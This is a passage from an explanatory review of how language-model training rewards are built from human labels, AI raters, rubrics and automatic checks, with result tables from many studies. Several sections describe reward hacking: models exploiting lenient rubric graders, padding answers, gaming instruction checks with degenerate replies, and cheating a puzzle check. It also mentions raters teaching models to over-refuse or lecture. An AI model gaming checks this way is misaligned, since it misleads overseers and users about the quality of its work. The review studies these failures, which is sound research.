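If the small model predicts 90% and the others predict 40%, the expected error is 0.49. If they all predict 90%, it is 0.09, so a human label would be more useful on the first pair. WAPA then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly, and to any group the developer wants to favour. In the main experiment, someone whose labels scored 75% counted about 1.6 times as much as someone at 85%, and members of a chosen group counted double.

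The table shows one of the datasets, with labels for 20% of the comparisons. The scores are 100% minus the average squared error of the labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the population.

| How the labels were chosen | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI predictions only | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random choice | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WAPA, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
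| WAPA, with both priorities | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Favouring one group can take labels away from people who need them more. When the extra weight for poorly represented people was switched off, doubling the priority group's weight raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points. But the group, a tenth of the population, then received more than a third of the labels, and the scores of the worst-represented people fell.

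These figures describe the training labels, assuming that every purchased label is perfect. The trained models changed less. WAPA closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI predictions and training on all the true labels, while the best competing method closed 50 to 59%. But WAPA's lead over that method was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the whole gap was probably one or two points wide. Changing whose judgments had priority clearly affected the labels but had almost no effect on the models. In the two datasets where the researchers varied these priorities, no score on people from the training data moved by more than 0.13 points.

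This experiment also took its preferences from synthetic profiles rather than real people, except in a separate test on survey answers that did not involve training a model. Thirteen real raters later ranked answers by how well they suited a profile. They ranked WAPA's model about the same as one trained on all the labels, but put the fully labelled model first more often (38% of the time, compared with 27%). Ding and colleagues call for tests in which the people being represented judge the answers themselves.

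### Do these methods reduce distortion or only cost?

Most of these results, apart from some of the Skywork benchmarks, measure how closely cheap labels match human ones. Such comparisons are good evidence of savings, but like the first of the three yardsticks introduced earlier, they can't reveal a mistake that the human labels share.

Correcting an AI rater with ordinary human labels can even make its ratings worse. In the earlier example, suppose A is always the more accurate answer and B the more confident one. The AI prefers the accurate answer 62% of the time, and people prefer it 55% of the time. The corrected figure of 56% better estimates what people would choose, but a developer who overruled the AI with people's votes on individual pairs would be training a model to sound confident.

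The same methods can reduce distortion if the human sample consists of careful reference labels. $5,000 buys either 10,000 quick judgments at 50 cents each or 500 thorough checks against sources at $10 each. On factual questions, the checks may well be the better purchase, because they can correct the AI's labels towards the facts instead of towards the raters' habits.

People should spend some of their checks on a random sample of the pairs where the AI seems reliable. In the example at the start, the AI made 1,050 mistakes on the 9,000 pairs that no person saw. Checking 300 of those pairs at random would find about 35 mistakes, enough to show whether most of them favoured the longer or more agreeable answer.

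## Can people write the standard and leave an AI to apply it?

A developer can ask people to describe a good answer and have an AI rater check new answers against the description. This written standard can cover every answer a model gives, while a preference label covers only one pair of answers. The standard may be a short list of principles for all conversations, rules for one kind of request, or a rubric for a single prompt.

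Take the earlier question about who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize and what she won it for. A person might write four criteria and give each a weight. The AI rater decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Marie Curie | 4 | Met | Met |
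| Says she won the 1903 physics prize for research on radioactivity | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no false statements | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Names the two people she shared the prize with | 1 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | 12 | 4/12, or 33% | 11/12, or 92% |

The rubric puts answer A, which confidently names the wrong prize, far behind.

That result depends on the AI rater applying the rubric correctly. A lenient AI rater might mark the second criterion as met because answer A mentions 1903 and two radioactive elements, overlooking the false claim about chemistry. Answer A would then also score 11/12, and training on these scores would not favour the correct answer.

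### From principles to rubrics

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels with AI labels for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model produced the harmlessness labels by choosing which of two answers better followed a principle. Anthropic wanted a standard that was easier to inspect and that it could change without collecting new labels. It also hoped to stop the model from evading difficult questions.

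*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training on AI labels with training on human labels for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance on all three. Training on AI labels also produced better results than training a model only to imitate good answers, even when the labels came from an identical copy of the model about to be trained.

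Two models can perform equally well overall but have different faults. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that people prefer an answer with the probability that an AI prefers it. Any consistent difference between these probabilities becomes part of what the model learns.

OpenAI later used narrower rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) were concerned that without precise instructions, human raters could teach a model to be too cautious or to lecture users. They wrote rules, such as one against judgmental refusals, and had an AI grader apply them. They then added the resulting score to that of a reward model trained on human preferences. The trained model scored 97.1 on F1, which is high only when two other measures are both high, compared with 91.7 for a version trained on human feedback. The researchers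 attribute the gain to a better balance between safety and usefulness.

### Who should write the rubric?

Rubrics for individual prompts are even more specific, but someone has to write thousands of them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write them. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which doctors wrote rubrics. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts, using the doctors' rubrics.

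| What GPT-4o-mini used to score training answers | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| The doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors' rubrics, but only when the model writing them had a reference answer. When an expert wrote that answer, human knowledge still entered the process, but earlier. GPT-4o-mini also graded the paper's main results, so some of the gains may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts.

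In all three rubric conditions, GPT-4o-mini read the criteria and gave one score out of 10 instead of adding up weights, so the AI rater, not the developer, determined how much each criterion counted. Gunjal and colleagues found that this single score worked better overall than a fixed sum.

A harder test found a much larger gap between human and model-written rubrics. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer. Seven AI raters then tried to pick the answer that people had preferred:

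| What the AI raters used | Accuracy across the seven |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 39 to 57% |
| Their own rubrics | 47 to 60% |
| Human-written rubrics | 73 to 85% |

Each AI rater gained 22 to 28 points from switching to the human rubrics, though the gain would probably be smaller on easier pairs.

One prompt was a request for code to convert SQL database queries for use with MongoDB, a different kind of database, in "all the cases". The human-written rubric required the answer to state that covering every case was unrealistic. The model-written rubric required particular programming libraries and full coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that explained the limits and offered a partial solution.

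Generating more model-written rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 58.0% with its own rubrics and 75.4% with two human-written criteria per prompt. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that people had written.

Newer methods have narrowed this gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced it on RubricBench from 24.1 points to 0.3. The method learns criteria that separate similar answers in preference data, so people go back to supplying labels. If those labels favour long answers, the learned criteria may too.

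*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses no preference labels. Its system drafts several rubrics, checks which criteria separate example answers, and removes shallow ones. Across five benchmarks, its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best alternative's did. This comparison measures agreement with experts' criteria, which may have gaps of their own.

People can also revise draft rubrics or supply examples. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics on 200 training examples and found that those revised by people were generally stricter than those from three AI models. The researchers suggest that people mainly fixed vague or permissive criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts from expert writing and searches for criteria that separate it from a model's own text. Experts therefore don't have to explain what makes their writing good, but the researchers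 acknowledge that the learned rubrics may still be biased towards their own model.

### Learning to pass the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model trains against a rubric for a long time. It distinguishes mistakes in applying the rubric from gaps in the rubric itself.

To measure the mistakes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI rater. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the AI rater had newly marked as met and calculated how many the whole panel rejected.

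| AI rater used in training | Medical criteria wrongly credited | Science criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak AI rater, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. The same problem appeared in the medical run, where the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

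The AI raters made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer had not made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The lenient treatment of answer A in the Curie example combines the first and third. Giving each requirement its own criterion, as the RubricBench annotators did, should reduce the first kind of mistake but would help less with the other two.

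A strong AI rater did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but without them it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

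Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' content may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric lists. In the Curie example, a ten-paragraph answer could meet all four criteria, because none of them mentions length.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not retrain the model with more negative criteria. They also ran each training set-up only once and had no people compare the final answers. Another group had generated most of these rubrics automatically, so the experiment is weaker evidence about rubrics that experts write. But the doctors' rubrics in HealthBench have a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including content.

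Adding negative criteria may not be enough if a model writes them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written "pitfall" criteria left their HealthBench result unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's likely mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. Reading some of the trained model's answers and adding a criterion for each new fault would be a good use of experts' time.

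*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit a fixed list, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair missing or vague criteria before training starts.

*Rubric Dropout* detects the problem by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model. If both reward longer answers, their scores can rise together and the comparison will miss the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting known biases in an AI judge, so they can see when a model starts to exploit them.

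### Giving the AI rater people's reasons

Some standards are hard to write in advance. Whether an assistant should mention someone's illness in an email, for example, depends on who will read it and why. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge such cases and then gave those judgments to an AI rater.

The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages or other actions by AI assistants, with 3,516 sets of annotations from 599 people. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better response, and explained why. They answered before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two responses and could revise their answers afterwards.

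Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of using these annotations to train an assistant:

- **An AI rater that reads the annotations.** For each prompt, it receives the original pair of responses and everything people wrote about them, then uses this as guidance when it compares new responses. On average, about 2.5 people had annotated each training prompt.
- **A trained reward model.** It learns from annotations across the whole training set, then scores new responses without seeing what people wrote about that prompt.

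They trained three small open models each way. The table shows the share of responses on 200 test prompts that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | With the trained reward model | With the AI rater that reads annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

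People's annotations clearly mattered. When the researchers used the same untrained models as raters without any annotations, the assistants got worse.

The comparison between the two methods is not entirely fair, because the AI rater received people's explanations and their labels for omissions, while the reward model learned only from their preferences and their labels for leaks. Averaged over the three assistants, the leak rate was 37% with both methods, and the omission rate was 61% with the reward model and 51% with the AI rater. The AI rater therefore did better only on omissions, which the reward model was not trained to detect. Training a reward model on all the annotations would show whether having an AI rater read them for each prompt helps in itself.

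The evaluation also relied on AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read people's annotations for the test prompts. To check this approach, the researchers carefully labelled 60 responses themselves and used kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement. Across four AI judges, average agreement on leaks was 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 when the judges saw people's annotations of the other response in the pair. Both averages were below the 0.62 reached by the majority vote of the original annotators.

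Agreement among the AI judges rose more, from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks. Some of this rise may come from the judges copying the same annotators' mistakes.

If an AI rater depends on annotations for each prompt, people have to annotate every new training prompt. A trained reward model can score prompts that no person has seen, so it may still be the better choice when a developer has many more prompts than annotators.

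### Does an AI rater remove the raters' distortions?

An AI rater does not get tired, and a developer can give it the same instructions for every answer, which removes many of the differences between individual raters. Some random error remains, though. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI rater often gave different verdicts when the researchers ran it again on the same sentence.

Leaving an AI to apply the standard also replaces many people's habits with one model's. If that model favours confident answers, it can do so across millions of labels, with no other rater to disagree. A good rubric limits this but does not prevent it. In one RubricBench case, an AI rater noted that an answer failed an essential requirement for complete, reusable code, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

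Broad principles leave the AI rater even more freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges, who must decide what a law means when its principles conflict or do not cover a case. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers from two public sets of safety preferences from Anthropic and Peking University. For each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, GPT-4o decided which answer followed the principle better, or that neither did.

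At least two principles favoured different answers in 15 to 20% of pairs. The researchers used these conflicts to work out how each rater ranked the principles. They then calculated the percentage of principle pairs that two raters ranked in opposite orders, from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones.

| Compared with the human raters | Anthropic data | Peking University data |
|---|---|---|
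| Reward models trained by the researchers on the human labels | 14 to 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

In the Anthropic data, human raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three commercial models mostly gave the highest priority to supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. A developer could give people and an AI rater the same list of principles and still get labels that reflect different priorities.

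Human raters also went against the principles in 29% of the Anthropic pairs where the principles did not conflict, while GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o had also decided what each principle required, so its lower rate doesn't show that it is the more careful rater. The human raters had never been given these 21 principles, so some of their apparent mistakes may be reasonable choices under a different standard. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o could favour its views.

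Developers can reduce the AI rater's discretion by stating which principle takes priority when two conflict, or by using fixed weights, as in the Curie rubric. Whoever writes the standard then makes that decision. The RubricBench annotators worked in pairs, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective ones. This filtering is sensible when a prompt has a correct answer. On a question of values, it would remove a minority's view before the AI rater had judged any answers. Having different groups write separate rubrics and comparing the scores would at least reveal the disagreement.

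### What do developers disclose?

Lambert describes how AI feedback has spread from choosing between two answers to scoring answers against rubrics. Outsiders still do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind today's leading models. Company researchers, including Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI and Tamber and colleagues at ServiceNow, published detailed methods in 2026. But these papers describe experiments on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, not the data behind a leading commercial model.

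Publishing the principles helps, but it leaves out much of what determines the labels. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explained that under an earlier constitution, its Claude models used one principle at a time when revising or comparing answers. Each principle came up many times during training, but not for every answer. Buyl and colleagues point out that this leaves open how conflicts between principles are settled. If each principle is equally likely to be selected, for instance, expressing the same idea in three principles gives it three times the influence.

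To judge whether a model's training data reflects people's standards, outsiders would need to know who wrote the principles or rubrics, which qualities people still labeled, and which model labeled the rest. They would also need that model's error rate on labels that people had checked carefully.

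## Can automatic checks correct a reward learned from human preferences?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 15% of 80. One answer has a friendly explanation of percentages and a worked example, but gives the final result as 15. The other is just the correct number, 12. Hurried raters may prefer the longer answer, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score it higher. A short program can check whether the final number is 12, regardless of how friendly the explanation is.

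Training on automatic checks alone is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, but most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. Many developers therefore combine these checks with a reward learned from human preferences, and have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

### What can a program check?

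| Property | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a maths problem | Compare it with a known answer | A right answer written in another form |
| Working code | Run tests | Bugs that no test covers |
| A length limit or required word | Count | Whether the text is any good |
| A factual claim | Search for a source and compare | Bad sources, or a misreading of a good one |
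| Tact, humour or taste | No reliable program exists | |

Fact-checking is the least automatic of these checks, because a language model usually has to choose the search terms and interpret what it finds.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues wrote checks for 58 kinds of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They kept only instructions that a short program could check. They acknowledge that some of these seem contrived, and that many of the limits real users set are not easy to check automatically.

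Even in mathematics, checking programs make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems whose solutions are hard to compare. The strictest program accepted only 10% of the correct answers. The best accepted 68% of them and no wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics, set to a low threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Programs and reward models tend to make opposite mistakes on such problems, which is a good reason to combine them.

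### Adding checks to the preference score

The simplest combination is a sum. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, define the reward as

total reward = λ × preference score + w₁ × check 1 + w₂ × check 2 + …

where λ and the w's are weights. Their system, RewardAgent, has two checks, one for facts and one for instructions. A router, which is a language model with a description of each check, reads the request and decides which to apply. A request for a 100-word biography might need both, and a request for a poem might need neither.

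The fact check looks only at claims on which the two answers differ, so it needs fewer searches. For the two Marie Curie answers described earlier, it would write a query about her 1903 prize, gather evidence, and score each answer. The instruction check lists requirements such as length and format, writes a small program to test each one, and repairs any program that fails to run. Its score is the share of requirements that the answer meets. Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.

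The researchers tested whether the system could pick the better of two answers. The table shows scores on the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, the knowledge questions in the JudgeBench benchmark, and the hardest part of their own instruction-following test. The overall score also includes easier questions.

| Source of the reward | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | Instructions, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
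| Preference model alone | 34.6% | 51.9% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 15.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| RewardAgent, using GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 72.5% |
| The same, with web search | 59.7% | 60.7% | 76.1% | 70.3% |

On the hard RM-Bench questions, the preference model did worse than guessing because the worse answers have the more appealing style. The checks corrected many of these mistakes, which is evidence that they made the reward less distorted.

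Checking responses in specific steps worked better than asking GPT-4o mini for a single overall score. When the researchers replaced the fact check with such a score, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat questions fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the instruction check in the same way lowered accuracy on the instruction test from 75.5% to 60.4%.

Choosing the right check by hand instead of using the router added only 2 to 4 points with GPT-4o mini. With the smaller Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%, so a weak router can lose most of the benefit of a good check.

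The main version of the fact check relied only on what GPT-4o mini had learned in training, which makes it closer to an AI rater than to a program. Using web search made the results slightly worse, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the searches returned irrelevant or unreliable material.

The researchers also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using the smaller version of RewardAgent to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. Before this training, the model scored 54.8% on trivia questions. Training on the preference score alone lowered this to 51.6%, while training on the combined score raised it to 55.3%. On a test of following checkable instructions, the model scored 58.2% after training on the combined score and 52.7% after training on the preference score alone. The researchers did not train a model on the checks alone.

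### How large should the bonus be?

Peng and colleagues' weight of 1 may be too small for another reward model. Suppose a wrong answer has a preference score of 2.0 and a right one has 1.2. The table shows the effect of giving the right answer a bonus for passing a check. The last two columns use the earlier formula for the ideal result of training and assume both answers are equally likely at the start.

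| Bonus | Total for the wrong answer | Total for the right answer | Right answers after training, τ = 1 | Right answers after training, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.2 | 31% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 43% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 55% | 88% |

A bonus of 0.5 leaves the wrong answer ahead, so a strongly optimised model still gives it nearly every time. The bonus has to be larger than the gap in preference scores, which is 0.8 here but might be 3 for another pair. Multiplying every preference score by ten would also multiply the necessary bonus by ten.

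The gap can also widen during training. When Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check problems using only a reward model's scores, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in about 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. A bonus large enough at the start could have become too small long before then.

This dependence on the weight disappears if an answer that fails the check can never rank above one that passes. But then the preference score can't correct the checker's mistakes. If the program rejects a right answer because it is written as "twelve" instead of "12", that answer can't rank above one that passes, however high its preference score.

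### Gating and ranking within groups

There are several ways to apply such a rule. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, two right and two wrong:

| Answer | Preference score | Adding 0.5 for passing | Gating | Ranking within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Right but terse | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
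| Right and clear | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Gating gives the preference score only to answers that pass an automatic check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this by multiplying two rewards, one from a check and one for resembling human demonstrations. The paper compares multiplying the rewards with adding them, first on a number puzzle where a model can easily learn to cheat the check. Cheating still earned a positive reward when the two were added, but when they were multiplied, the reward fell to zero once the human-resemblance signal detected the cheating. The two methods performed similarly on a bug-fixing task, where even the sum encouraged small, human-like repairs.

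A gate that sets the scores of failing answers to zero works only if passing answers score above zero. Reward-model scores have no natural zero point, so a right answer might score −0.5, which is lower than the 0 the gate gives a wrong answer. Developers can avoid this by shifting the scores above zero before applying the gate, or by giving failing answers a reward below the lowest passing score.

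*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a narrower gate, a veto that cancels any positive preference score when a detector finds a known flaw in a picture, but leaves negative scores unchanged. Avoiding the flaw earns no bonus, so the veto doesn't give the model a new reward to exploit. But it only caps a flawed picture's score at 0, so that picture can still outrank an unflawed one with a negative score.

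Gating also gives no training signal when every answer fails. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above average. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will be wrong 66% of the time, and a gate will give them the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that gating stopped its model from exploiting bonuses for good behaviour, but warns about this problem on hard tasks. It recommends training on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

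Tao and colleagues' method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), avoids the problem by ranking answers within the groups that pass and fail. It first calculates each answer's position in its group:

position = (score − lowest score in group) / (highest − lowest score in group)

A failing answer then gets −α + 2α × position, and a passing answer gets 1 − β + 2β × position. With α and β at 0.05, as in the table above, failing answers range from −0.05 to 0.05 and passing ones from 0.95 to 1.05. The two ranges don't overlap if α + β is less than 1. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

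The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the reward model alone, a checking program alone, or HERO, using 2,000 maths problems in each run. The table shows average accuracy on two groups of tests, those whose answers are easy for a program to check and those whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers by comparing them to reference answers.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
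|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Check only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Check only | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead over the best alternative was less than 3 points when the training problems were hard to check. On those problems, training with the check alone left the model slightly below its initial score of 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests.

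Tao and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards with three different weights. The best sum reached 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests, almost the same as the check alone. On one hard-to-check test of 250 problems, the best sum scored 61.4%, the check alone 61.0% and HERO 73.2%. Without the extra weight on certain prompts, HERO scored 60.8% on the easy-to-check tests and 69.4% on the hard-to-check test, so ranking within groups accounts for much of its lead over adding the rewards.

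HERO is good evidence about how to combine two rewards, but weaker evidence that checks can correct human bias, because its reward model was trained on checkable maths answers rather than people's preferences. HERO also relies on the reward model alone to rank the answers when all the answers to a prompt fail the check. If the reward model scores polished mistakes above clumsy ones, training on those prompts will make the mistakes more polished.

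*VeriGate* (2026) gives further evidence for tying a learned reward to an automatic check. Its learned reward scores each step of a model's reasoning. Training on that reward alone raised the score quickly but barely improved the accuracy of final answers. When a check on the final answer controlled the reward's use, the score and accuracy rose together.

### What happens to qualities that no check covers?

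A model trained on checks alone can neglect whatever the checks don't measure. Pyatkin and colleagues took Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from preference data, and trained it further with a reward for obeying checkable instructions. IFEval and IFBench measure how often a model obeys such instructions, and IFBench uses kinds of instruction that were absent from the training data. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to measure how appealing the model's answers are in general.

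| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data only | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then checks with a preference bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In one case, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the answer to include certain keywords, highlighting and at least 972 words. An over-optimised model ignored the question and repeated the keywords in bold.

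The preference bonus in the last row applies only to answers that meet at least one requirement. Such an answer gains 1 point if its preference score is above 7 and loses half a point otherwise. Adding the bonus restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the improvement on new kinds of instruction.

Even with the gate, a high preference score can still outweigh a failed check. If each requirement is worth 1 point, an answer that meets two of three requirements and has a high preference score gets 3 points, while one that meets all three but has a low preference score gets 2.5. This happens because the good and bad preference scores differ by 1.5 points, which is more than one requirement is worth.

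Newer models still have this problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to answer a request while including exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the check. Three AI judges gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement. Across the leading models they tested, those that met more requirements tended to give worse answers.

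Yoon and colleagues then trained small models in five set-ups. With checks alone, the average rate of meeting requirements rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Strengthening the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem. For one model, when the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, the success rate rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

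To keep answers relevant to the request, they next added a reward for answers that the starting model would have been likely to give if the user had set no requirements. But in one model, this second reward produced long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even though both parts of the reward increased.

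Their solution, CALIF, adds a small fixed bonus only when an answer's likelihood falls within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the starting model's answer when it had to meet the requirements, and the upper limit comes from its answer without them. Above the upper limit, the whole reward falls to zero, so repetition is no longer rewarded. Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF met 34.6% of requirements with a quality score of 4.59. It raised the share of requirements met by less than checks alone did, but avoided their loss of quality.

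CALIF uses no human preferences, so Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus from an AI judge. Training with a judge generally produced higher quality scores than CALIF but less obedience. The judge used the same scoring instructions in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation, so the quality comparison probably favours the judge. Tests with human raters would better show which model people prefer.

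### Turning people's comments into yes-or-no checks

Another approach is to make human feedback more like a check. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn comments that people had written about pairs of answers into yes-or-no judgments. A comment that the code was hard to follow might become "code readability: no".

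The language model had to quote the part of the comment that supported each judgment. The researchers then kept only judgments about principles that all the annotators for an answer had mentioned in similar terms, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. Three volunteers reviewed 126 of the results, and a majority of them agreed with 88.9%. The filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes concerns that only one person noticed.

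A reward model trained on these judgments takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and estimates the probability p that the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is ln(p / (1 − p)). Because the reward comes from a model's estimate, RLBFF is more like an AI rater applying a rubric than a program running a test.

RLBFF was 80.5% accurate on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 64.2% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on similar data, but it was less accurate on the easy part (85.5% versus 89.2%). RLBFF therefore relied less on appealing style. It was also more accurate on JudgeBench (76.3% versus 68.9%).

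The JudgeBench result depends on the choice of principle. The researchers used a different principle for each category. For reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which is an odd choice because those questions test correctness. With accuracy as the principle for every category, the score was 70.9%, only 2 points above the Bradley-Terry model.

Training with RLBFF raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0% to 55.6%, while training with a Bradley-Terry reward raised it to 47.5%. But only the RLBFF reward model in this experiment reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, so some of the difference between them may come from the reasoning. The result supports RLBFF as an improvement over one kind of preference reward. The experiment didn't include a model trained only on programmed checks, so it doesn't show whether RLBFF beats running tests where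 tests exist.

### When does a second signal protect against the first?

A check corrects a preference model only when it catches wrong answers that the preference model overrates. Suppose the preference model overrates 20% of all wrong answers and the check accepts 10% of all wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of wrong answers get past both, but this rises to 10% if the preference model also overrates every wrong answer the check accepts.

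Training then makes answers that exploit errors in both signals more common, as it does with sycophancy. If 2% of a model's answers exploit both and score 1 point more than the others, their share rises to 13% at τ = 0.5 and to more than 99% at τ = 0.1. If their share started at 10%, it would reach 45% at τ = 0.5. Using two signals with separate errors gives some protection under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can still find the few answers that both signals score incorrectly.

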